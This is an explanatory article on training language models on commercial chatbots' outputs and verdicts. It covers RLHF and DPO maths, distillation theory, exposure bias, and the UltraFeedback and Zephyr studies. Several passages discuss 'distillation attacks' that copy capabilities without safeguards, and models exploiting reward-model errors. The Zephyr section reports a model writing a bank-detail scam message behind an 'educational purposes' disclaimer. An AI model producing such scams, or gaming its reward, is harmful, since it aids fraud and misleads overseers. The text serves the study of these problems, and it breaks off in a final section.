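# Training on the Outputs of Aligned Commercial Chatbots as a Source of Human Feedback

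## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Developers can train a language model on answers written by another company's chatbot. That company trained its chatbot partly on the judgments of people it paid to compare replies, so the new model may indirectly learn from some of this human feedback, at a small fraction of the original cost. How much of the feedback carries over, and in what form, is disputed.

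A small team might download a language model that can only continue text. Asked "How do I treat a wasp sting?", the model may reply "How do I treat a bee sting?", because on many web pages one question follows another. The team then pays to send about 50,000 questions and instructions to a commercial chatbot, and trains its own model to reproduce the replies. The trained model answers the wasp question and adds that anyone who has trouble breathing should see a doctor. The chatbot is called the teacher, and the team's model is called the student. The student has learned behavior that the chatbot's owner paid people to teach, although nobody on the team has judged any of the answers. Stanford researchers made *Alpaca* in much this way in 2023, from 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

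### From base model to aligned chatbot

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its training text includes many answers to questions, but nothing in its training favours answering over any other plausible continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Most later methods are based on the one in that paper.

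The process begins with demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts written by people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote such answers, and trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with answers of this kind. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.

Demonstrations are slow to write, and recognising a good answer is easier than composing one. So the contractors next ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. These pairs are called preference data. They are noisy, because any two contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time.

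OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a contractor would prefer one to the other. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If one score is two points higher, the contractor is predicted to prefer that answer about 88% of the time.

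In the last stage, the language model responds to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each response without a person reading it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its supervised version, because a model optimized too strongly for the score exploits the reward model's mistakes. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

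Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which suggests that much of a chatbot's usefulness comes from a comparatively small amount of training on human feedback.

An aligned chatbot is a model that has had further training of this sort, partly on human feedback, to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. "Aligned" has a narrow meaning here. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large. Some companies also use models for part of the judging. Anthropic has a model compare answers using a written list of principles, a method called constitutional AI. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes this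 as the earliest documented large-scale use of machine-made data in RLHF. A model's preference judgements are called AI feedback. With Claude, some of the human influence comes through the principles that people wrote.

### What a paying customer can see

Developers usually access a commercial chatbot through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts and receive replies. They get little besides the replies, and the company keeps the contractors' rankings, the instructions given to the contractors, the reward model and the chatbot's parameters.

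Some interfaces return a few token probabilities along with the text. A customer can ask OpenAI for the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position in the reply, but only up to 20 of them, out of a vocabulary of many thousands, according to the company's technical reference, *Create chat completion*. Support also varies by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that several recent models returned errors when asked for two or more candidate tokens per position.

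Newer chatbots also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this too stays hidden. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens without seeing them; according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, they can request only a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists two settings for most uses of Claude, one that returns a summary and one that returns an empty field. Both return the full reasoning only in encrypted form. When OpenAI first hid the reasoning of its o1 model, it gave competitive advantage as one reason. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models training on it.

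The customer does control the prompts put to the teacher. Their coverage, meaning the range of situations they include, matters a good deal for the rest of the argument. If the small team asks only about cooking and spreadsheets, it will never see how the chatbot responds to someone who wants to poison a neighbour.

### Two senses of distillation

Training on another model's outputs is usually called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI and Anthropic belong, uses the word for any process in which one model learns to replicate another's "knowledge and capabilities" by training on that model's outputs. This loose sense is the common one today.

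The strict sense of distillation is older. It goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, and it uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. Suppose someone asks the teacher for something dubious, and the reply so far is "I". The teacher might give "can't" a probability of 70%, "won't" 20% and "can" 10%. Distillation in the strict sense, called logit distillation from here on, trains the student to match that whole distribution. If q(k) is the teacher's probability of token k and p(k) is the student's, the penalty at this position is −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over the vocabulary. The penalty is smallest when the two distributions are identical.

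The small team has only one reply instead of such a distribution. The next word in that reply happened to be "can't", so supervised fine-tuning applies the penalty −log p("can't"). That single word doesn't show whether "can" was nearly as likely or very unlikely.

The two methods are closely related. If the team asked the same question a thousand times, the replies would occur in roughly the proportions 70, 20 and 10. Replies are samples from the distribution that logit distillation uses directly, so training on enough of them moves the student in the same direction, with more noise. Lambert traces the link to Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush, who in 2016 wanted a student to match its teacher over whole sequences. They could not sum over every sequence a model might produce, so they used one likely output in place of the full set.

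Logit distillation is usually out of reach through a commercial interface, since it needs q(k) for every token. In Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the technical form "not actually possible from API models". That may be slightly too strong where an interface returns 20 candidates, because the top 20 often hold most of the probability and a developer could match those. But matching token by token also often requires the teacher and student to split text into tokens the same way, and different companies' models split it differently. "Distillation" without a qualifier therefore means the loose sense below.

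### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky (2023), a writer best known for warning about the dangers of AI, gave an early version of the argument in a thread about Alpaca. A base model is hugely expensive to train, but the text it learns from is mostly there for anyone to collect. Fine-tuning is the reverse: it takes little computing, and rests on proprietary data that is expensive to produce. Yudkowsky's observation was that a chatbot's inputs and outputs give away this second part, so that a competitor with a comparable base model can copy the fine-tuning far more cheaply than it could copy the whole system. The worry in the thread was commercial. Carried over to alignment, the argument has five premises:

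1. Human feedback changes which answers the chatbot gives.
2. The chatbot's answers therefore carry a trace of that feedback.
3. A student can learn the trace by imitating the answers.
4. Imitation costs far less than collecting the feedback again.
5. So the teacher's alignment passes to the student.

The first claim is about as well supported as any in the field. InstructGPT and GPT-3 share an architecture but differ in fine-tuning, and contractors could easily tell their answers apart. The second claim follows almost immediately if "trace" means only a change in the odds of one answer over another. The fourth claim depends largely on prices. By Lambert's 2026 figures, a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while a model's costs less than a cent.

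The third needs more care. Alpaca did learn to follow instructions, so imitation works to some degree, but not reliably. Interconnects mentions many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a series of students on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data to test how well this cheap method works. As the title suggests, they were skeptical of it.

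The fifth premise is the disputed one. It is really the conclusion, and the other four do not establish it. They show that some effects of the human feedback pass to a model trained on the chatbot's outputs, but they leave open whether enough of the right effects do so for the model to count as aligned.

Some companies whose chatbots serve as teachers dispute that student models inherit their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American developers put in place. Its later help page, *Preserved thinking*, warns that students can inherit capabilities without the protections against misuse. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, and refers to replicating capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". Anthropic may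 well be right, but it sells the teacher model and wants the practice stopped, so measurements are needed to check its claim.

The word "retain" also conflates inheritance with retention. Inheritance is whether a base model, which has no safeguards to lose, gains any from the teacher. Many developers instead start from a model that someone else has already aligned, and retention is whether that model keeps its safe behaviour through the new training. A student could do badly on one and well on the other.

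The range of prompts also complicates the companies' case. Interconnects notes that the campaigns Anthropic described mostly targeted reasoning, coding and software tool use, and such prompts seldom call for a refusal. If a student model lacked safeguards after such a campaign, that would show that nobody had tried to copy them, but not whether they can be copied.

Some safeguards sit outside the chatbot's answers. For example, OpenAI's interface can cut a reply short when a separate content filter flags it. A student model trained to imitate the remaining text does not acquire a filter, however well it imitates.

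### Four things that might transfer separately

Much of the disagreement over the fifth premise comes from the word "alignment", which covers several kinds of behaviour. Even the teacher, InstructGPT, improved on some of these more than others. Contractors clearly preferred its outputs to GPT-3's, and when it worked from a supplied text it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but only when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and it was not significantly better on two standard tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues had also put helpfulness first during training wherever it conflicted with avoiding harm. A perfect copy of InstructGPT would therefore have been a willing assistant but only slightly safer than GPT-3.

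Instruction-following and manner are the easiest things to copy from a chatbot, because every answer displays them. In a dataset of fifty thousand replies, each one is an example of taking a request seriously, keeping to the point and sounding like a polite assistant.

Refusal of harmful requests appears only when somebody makes a harmful request, so it depends heavily on coverage. It is also fairly easy to measure. Researchers put a fixed set of harmful requests to a model and count the share that it carries out, its harmful compliance rate. (Papers often call this the attack success rate.)

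Broad dispositions are harder to define. They are tendencies that should hold even in situations for which nobody wrote a prompt, such as being candid about uncertainty, not flattering users, and staying even-tempered with hostile ones. The effects of feedback can generalise surprisingly widely. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English and contained very little code, yet the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. This doesn't show that a student that has seen only the teacher's text would generalise as widely, and no single answer is enough to judge whether it does.

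Finally, a student may copy a teacher's behaviour without learning the reasons behind it. A teacher that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may add that the information could get people killed. The student can learn to write the same sentence even if danger to life has no bearing on which requests it refuses. It may have learned only that certain words go with certain replies. The difference would show when a request's wording is misleading, such as when a programmer asks how to kill a process, or when someone asks for something lethal in the vocabulary of a school chemistry lesson. Imitation is weakest at teaching these reasons, because the companies mostly withhold the reasoning that led to a refusal. It is also unsettled how far the teachers themselves act on such reasons, and a student is unlikely to learn them from its teacher's answers if the teacher never had them.

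## How a chatbot's answers carry the human feedback behind them

The effect of human feedback on an idealised chatbot's answers has an exact mathematical form, which follows from the quantity that RLHF is designed to maximise.

### The target of RLHF and its solution

Let x be a prompt and y a possible answer. A language model gives each answer a probability, written π(y|x). Reinforcement learning starts from a reference model, π_ref, which in InstructGPT's case had already learned from the contractors' demonstrations. The reward model gives each answer a score, r(x,y). Training then looks for the model π with the highest value of

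average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over the training prompts and π's own answers to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single prompt, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the sum over all answers of π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], using natural logarithms. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that π_ref rarely gave. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes and helps keep the model from giving one high-scoring answer every time.

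This problem has a known solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round:

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

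An answer's reward is therefore β times the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplied its probability, plus a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train models directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), did at least as well as the usual procedure at summarising and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

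### A worked example

In the wasp sting example, suppose that β = 1 and only three answers are possible. The starting model dodges the question 50% of the time, gives a rude reply ("Look it up yourself") 30% of the time, and gives proper first aid advice 20% of the time.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × exp(reward) | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
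| Rude | 0.30 | −1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Helpful | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.71 |

The products add up to 2.09, which is Z, and dividing each by 2.09 gives the last column.

The trained model doesn't give the helpful answer every time because the mixture in the table scores higher once the penalty is subtracted. Always giving the helpful answer would earn a reward of 2, but the penalty would be log(1/0.2), or 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The mixture has an average reward of 1.36 and a penalty of 0.63, which leaves about 0.74. If β were 0.5, the penalty for any given mixture would be half as large, and the trained model would give the helpful answer 95% of the time.

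Someone who asks the trained chatbot the question 1,000 times should get about 240 evasive replies, 50 rude ones and 710 helpful ones, give or take about 15. The starting model would have given about 500 evasive replies, 300 rude ones and 200 helpful ones. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so anyone who knows how the starting model behaved can detect the shift from the text of the replies alone.

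Recovering the rewards takes one more step. Training multiplied the probability of the helpful answer by 3.54 and that of the evasive answer by 0.48. The first factor is 7.39 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, which is the difference between the two rewards. Comparing the rude answer with the evasive one in the same way gives −1. This method recovers only differences between rewards, because the term with Z(x) adds the same unknown amount to every answer. Little is lost, since Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions which differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained model.

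A customer of a commercial chatbot has the 1,000 replies but usually not the starting model's probabilities. If the customer guesses that the starting model gave each answer a third of the time, the helpful answer appears to beat the evasive one by only 1.08, which would mean that contractors preferred it about 75% of the time instead of 88%. If the customer guesses that the starting model already behaved like the finished chatbot, the feedback appears to have changed nothing. Both guesses fit the replies perfectly. A customer who had the right starting model would also need β, and without it could recover only the ratios between the differences.

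Researchers can do the calculation when they have both the aligned model and its reference model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) adds up the gaps in log-probability between the two, token by token, and uses the total in place of a reward model's score. The estimates are poor for rare tokens because a tiny difference between two very small probabilities can make a huge ratio. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) deals with this by weighting each gap by the average of the two probabilities.

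### Copying the behaviour without the reward

The small team trains its student to reproduce the replies. Write q(y|x) for the teacher's probability of a whole answer and p(y|x) for the student's. The penalties for the individual tokens add up to −log p(y|x), and over many replies the average penalty approaches

−Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x) = −Σ q(y|x) log q(y|x) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term on the right is the teacher's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its answers are. Training the student doesn't change this term, so it can only reduce KL(q ‖ p), the forward KL divergence from teacher to student. In the example, a student that starts out answering like the original model has an average penalty of 1.37. The penalty reaches its minimum of 0.74 when the student gives the three answers in the teacher's proportions.

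The student learns the proportions of the teacher's answers without using a reward, and many different rewards could have produced those proportions. Suppose the team's base model already gave the helpful answer 70% of the time, the evasive one 20% and the rude one 10%. After training on the replies, it would match the teacher's 71%, 24% and 5%. But applying Rafailov's equation to the student before and after training would give the evasive answer a slightly higher implied reward than the helpful one, by about 0.17, because the evasive share grew by a fifth while the helpful share barely changed. The teacher's implied reward would rank the two answers in the opposite order, even though both models would give each answer to this question equally often.

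The company can also use its reward model to guide further training on new prompts. The team has nothing of the kind.

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) shows that if the forward KL between teacher and student over whole answers is L, their rates of any behaviour, such as refusing, can differ by at most √(L/2). When L is 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. This bound is attractive for safety because it covers even behaviours that nobody measured. But L adds up over the whole answer, so a KL of only 0.001 per token reaches 0.5 after 500 tokens, and the bound then allows a gap of 50 points.

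Forward KL also penalises the student only lightly for answers that the teacher never gives. If the student keeps the teacher's proportions but, 2% of the time, recommends something dangerous that the teacher would never suggest, the divergence rises by only 0.02. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), would be infinite, since it heavily penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns very low probability, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. Reverse KL would suit safety better, because much of safety consists of never saying certain things. But calculating it requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which commercial interfaces generally don't provide.

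### Prompts that nobody sent

The penalty is an average over the prompts that the team chose to send, so prompts outside that set don't affect it. Two students could fit all 50,000 replies perfectly, and one might still help a poisoner while the other refused. Collecting more replies to the same prompts would not distinguish the two, so better imitation cannot make up for limited coverage.

The formula for the optimum doesn't solve this, because it applies to each prompt separately. Feedback ranks different answers to the same question, and the formula doesn't connect a question about wasp stings to one about poison. The network connects them because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one question also changes the answers to others. Experiments are needed to find out in which direction those answers change.

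The teacher also had to generalise beyond its training prompts, but its owner chose those prompts and a reward model scored its answers to them. The student has to generalise again, from a different set of prompts and without scores.

The student's errors on rare prompts are nearly as easy to miss as its errors on absent ones. If 50 of the 50,000 prompts call for a refusal, and the student refuses those only half as often as the teacher does, the average penalty rises by about 0.0007, which the team would probably not notice.

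Yet a rare kind of prompt can also have far too much influence. In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where a very simple model cannot fit both a common context and a rare one. The rare context appears once in H cases, where H is the number of tokens in an answer. Because its penalties add up over all H tokens, the best-scoring model fits the rare context and gets the common one badly wrong, even with unlimited data. A real student model is much more flexible, but the case shows that the share of refusals in a dataset is a poor guide to their effect.

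### Rejected answers and degrees of preference

The contractors' rankings showed which answers were worse as well as which were better. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning on a teacher's text gives only a positive signal, so the student learns what good answers look like and never what to avoid. In theory this is a little too strong, because probabilities add up to one. Making the teacher's answers more likely makes others less likely, and a perfect copy would be rude exactly as often as the teacher is. But a developer who collects one reply per prompt cannot tell whether contractors rejected a missing answer or the starting model never wrote it.

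SODA tries to supply the missing rejected answers by taking them from the student. The student answers every prompt before any training, and Chen and colleagues treat the teacher's reply as the preferred answer and the student's as the rejected one. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, they train the student on these pairs with DPO. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and four students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, SODA matched or beat the best earlier methods in 15 of 16 comparisons.

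This method provides a negative signal with little effort, but it assumes that the teacher's answer is always better than the student's without comparing them. That steers the student away from its own earlier ways of answering, which may have little to do with what the contractors disliked. Asking the teacher to compare two answers gets closer to the contractors' judgements.

The strength of a preference is harder to recover. A helpful reply looks the same whether it outscored the evasive one by 0.1 or by 5. Collecting many replies to the same question shows how often each kind of answer appears, but that frequency reflects both the contractors' preferences and the base model's habits. An answer may be common because the contractors strongly preferred it or because the base model already tended to write it. The replies therefore don't show the size of the preference, which a developer would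 want to know when deciding how much helpfulness to give up for a safer answer.

### After the student's own mistakes

During training, the student model predicts each token from text that the teacher model wrote, but in use it continues from its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the teacher answers every request for a poison with "I can't help with that", the data contains no example of how to continue after "Sure, the easiest way is". A student that happens to start this way has not been trained to switch to a refusal.

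The classic analysis, from robotics and games, is Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which trained programs to imitate an expert, for instance at steering a car in a racing game. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. By step t, the chance that it has left the expert's path is at most about tε. In the worst case, it then gets every later step wrong. The theorem's limit on the number of mistakes over T steps is therefore T²ε, which grows with the square of T.

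If mistakes were isolated, a language model with ε at one in 10,000 would make 0.1 mistakes in an answer of 1,000 tokens. The upper bound is 100 mistakes for that answer and one for an answer of 100 tokens.

Lambert calls the bound an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. The bound assumes that the action at each step either matches the expert's or doesn't. But a chatbot has several acceptable next words, so a student that writes "won't" where the teacher happened to write "can't" has made no mistake. Training also measures the distance between distributions rather than the number of disagreements, which is what the theorem counts.

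Some papers apply the bound anyway. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) replaces the error rate with ε, the average distance between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, and concludes that the distance between their distributions over whole answers can grow with the square of the length. A tighter bound is possible. Replacing the teacher's tokens with the student's one at a time shows that the distance over whole answers is at most the length times ε, and by definition it can never exceed 1. Quadratic growth is correct when bounding the number of mistakes, because one early mistake can cause errors in hundreds of later tokens.

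In later theory, the problem depends more on the student than on the length of the answer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied the logarithmic penalty used to train language models. If the student can represent the teacher exactly and each answer receives one score within a fixed range, the number of examples the student needs does not have to grow with length. Quadratic growth can return if each step is scored separately and the teacher, like a chatbot, chooses partly at random.

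The problem is worse if the student is too limited to represent the teacher. According to Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, next-token training can then give a squared error larger than the best available student's by a factor proportional to sequence length. They mention distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as one case where this may happen.

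Experiments suggest the same. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve small models at arithmetic puzzles and mathematics, then fine-tuned the original models on the improved models' answers. This was enough for the originals to match their teachers. But a Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell well short of its teacher when it learned school mathematics from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far stronger model from another family. A start-up that copies a commercial chatbot is usually training a weaker model from a different family too. The two kinds of teacher also differed in style and much else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity, and none of the tasks involved refusals.

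The usual remedy for exposure bias is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher grades each token. This generally requires the teacher's probabilities, so it cannot be used with GPT-5 or Claude. That limitation may matter less than it once seemed. In a published comparison on mathematics, code and instruction-following, on-policy distillation scored 31.2 and fine-tuning 25.7. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* reran the comparison with better settings and with filtered answers from the same teachers that on-policy distillation used. Fine-tuning then scored 32.1, against 32.6 for on-policy distillation. Exposure bias is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the original gap.

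Some language models do make more mistakes after earlier ones, though. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and had them keep a running total over many turns. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. The experiment didn't test models trained to imitate a teacher, but it suggests that a student that answers without reasoning is more at risk from its own mistakes.

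### How much of the trace is human

The discussion so far assumes that the chatbot is the exact optimum for a reward that represents human judgement. Commercial chatbots don't meet either condition, because companies stop training before the chatbot reaches the optimum and train it in several stages with different aims.

Any aligned model can be written as the optimum of some "secret" reward, even if its training never used one, as *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) notes. This holds automatically when the reward is defined as β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each answer's probability. But this reward reflects everything training did, including any ways the chatbot learned to exploit the reward model's errors. A student model trained on the chatbot's answers copies the results of that exploitation too.

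A bigger difficulty is that in some training methods, people write principles and choose tasks but don't compare the answers. Besides constitutional AI, Lambert describes training with rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular prompt. For a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture, and a language model scores the answer. In mathematics and code, the reward may depend only on whether the answer is correct.

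Companies still train chatbots partly on human preferences, and Lambert reports that the leading ones treat this data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while models' judgements are consistent but biased. This difference probably affects what a student model learns from a chatbot's answers. Random disagreements among contractors tend to cancel out over thousands of answers, but a judging model's bias pushes the same way each time, leaving a regular pattern for the student to learn.

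Even a reward model trained on human comparisons has some preferences that don't come from those comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and on Google's Gemma differ in how they score words related to agency (roughly, achievement and independence) and communion (roughly, warmth and connection to others). The underlying language models differ in the same way. Some of what looks like the contractors' taste therefore comes from the text that the base model learned from.

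Nobody can tell from the answers how much each of these sources contributed. Suppose contractors' judgements account for 1.2 of the helpful answer's reward of 2, and a model's rubric score for the other 0.8. Since exp(1.2) × exp(0.8) = exp(2), the chatbot gives the same 710 helpful replies in 1,000 as it would if the whole reward had come from people. Even a customer who knew the starting model and β could recover only the total reward. This makes no difference to a developer who just wants a well-behaved student, but finding out how much *human* feedback the student has obtained would require the company's training records.

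## Using the chatbot as a judge of other answers

A developer can also use a commercial chatbot to judge answers it did not write. The small team would have its student answer the wasp question four times, then send the question and all four answers to the chatbot and ask it to score each one. It would then train the student to favour the high-scoring answers over the low-scoring ones. The chatbot replaces the contractors, and the rest of RLHF can stay much the same.

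### What a verdict adds to imitation

The student can learn from the chatbot's verdicts what to avoid as well as what to copy. If the student answers a request for a poison with "Sure, the easiest way is", the chatbot can give that reply a low score. Because the chatbot is judging the student's own mistakes, its verdicts also help with exposure bias. Scores also show how strongly the chatbot prefers one reply to another, which the student can't learn from a single reply.

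The usual way to train on verdicts is DPO. Let w be the preferred answer and l the rejected one, let p be the student's probability of an answer, and let p₀ be its probability before this stage. The penalty for the pair is

−log σ(β · [log p(w)/p₀(w) − log p(l)/p₀(l)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the penalty is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes w about 150 times likelier and l about 150 times less likely. The bracket is then 10, and the penalty falls to 0.31. That sounds like a huge change, but in an answer of 300 tokens it takes a shift of less than 2% per token. The penalty depends only on the gap between the two answers, so pushing the rejected one down counts as much as pushing the preferred one up.

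The judgments come from the chatbot itself, not from the company's reward model, which customers can't access. They reflect all of the chatbot's training. According to Lambert, that training now includes a lot of practice at judging, because laboratories and their customers both use the leading models as judges.

### UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset that made this method popular. Its 63,967 instructions came from six public datasets. For each instruction, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca to GPT-4, each wrote an answer. The pool included models of several sizes from the same family, so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.

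GPT-4 then received each instruction with its four answers and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It followed a written description of each score and gave a reason for each one it assigned. In separate requests, it wrote a critique of each answer. The roughly 256,000 answers yielded about 340,000 preference pairs.

To test the scores, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on them and had it predict which of two answers people had preferred. Trained on GPT-4's scores alone, the model was right 66.8% of the time on average across four human-labelled datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Adding human-labelled data to the training raised this to 71.0%. GPT-4's scores therefore reflected much, but not all, of what the human raters preferred.

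The researchers used the version of the reward model with human data for reinforcement learning on UltraLM, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot. In each of 80 rounds, UltraLM wrote 512 answers and the reward model scored them. UltraLM's average win rate against older OpenAI models, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. This is feedback on the student's own outputs, but some of it came directly from people.

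The four criteria did not include harmlessness. Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included safety conversations, and they warned that models trained on the data could still behave badly when given hostile prompts.

### Zephyr

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used no human comparisons. Their team at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, started from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters.

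The team first fine-tuned the model on conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The full set had 1.47 million conversations, but a model trained on all of them made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out the unwanted replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

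The scores came from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the answer with the highest average score became the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produced the final model. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, ten times larger and trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94 and GPT-4 itself 8.99. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and code.

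Tunstall and colleagues also trained versions with some training steps left out to see which steps mattered. AlpacaEval, the second test in the table, measures the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's answer.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Imitation of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.64 | 85.7% |
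| The same, then imitation of the top-scoring UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Imitation of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The model improved when it was trained to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones but got worse when it was trained to imitate the preferred answers, so the rejected answers seem to have mattered. The improvement is clear only on MT-Bench, because the 0.4-point difference on AlpacaEval is within the margin of error. DPO alone failed badly, since a base model has to learn the format of a conversation before it can learn which replies are better.

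In Zephyr, the judge scored only answers written by other models, so the student got no feedback on its own answers. Reducing the scores to a winner and a loser also discarded the size of the difference between their scores.

The method also did little to make the model refuse harmful requests, something Tunstall and colleagues said they had not considered. When asked to write a scam text message, the model wrote one that promised a free iPhone in return for bank details, then added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes.

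### When imitation does as well

Zephyr was fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and then trained on verdicts from GPT-4, a much stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that this gap between the two models explained most of the benefit from verdicts. They fine-tuned several base models on GPT-3.5 answers to a tenth of their prompts, then trained them on GPT-4's verdicts on answers to the rest. For most of the models, this clearly beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 answers to every prompt, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points.

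But fine-tuning the same base models on GPT-4's own answers worked as well as or better than using the verdicts. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the verdicts, the verdicts added little or nothing. The same was true of Claude. The test should have favoured verdicts, because the model that judged the training pairs also graded the trained models.

Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simplified simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The student's answers cluster around the 40th and the teacher's around the 80th. A judge can pick out the student's best answers, but it can't reward one near the 80th if the student never writes one. Copying the teacher's answers takes the student there directly. The judge's verdicts could take the student past the teacher only once the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher does.

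This also explains the odd row in Zephyr's table. The top-scoring UltraFeedback answer was only the best of four from randomly chosen models, so imitating it was not the same as imitating GPT-4.

It also shows why the case for human comparisons does not fully apply to chatbots. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a chatbot writes good answers easily, and comparing them can even take more computing because the model has to read several answers first. All of this evidence concerns following ordinary instructions. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether verdicts help a student model learn to refuse.

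### Later recipes, principles and rubrics

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps UltraFeedback's scoring scheme of four criteria and a five-point scale. It tries to choose the pairs of answers that will be most useful to judge.

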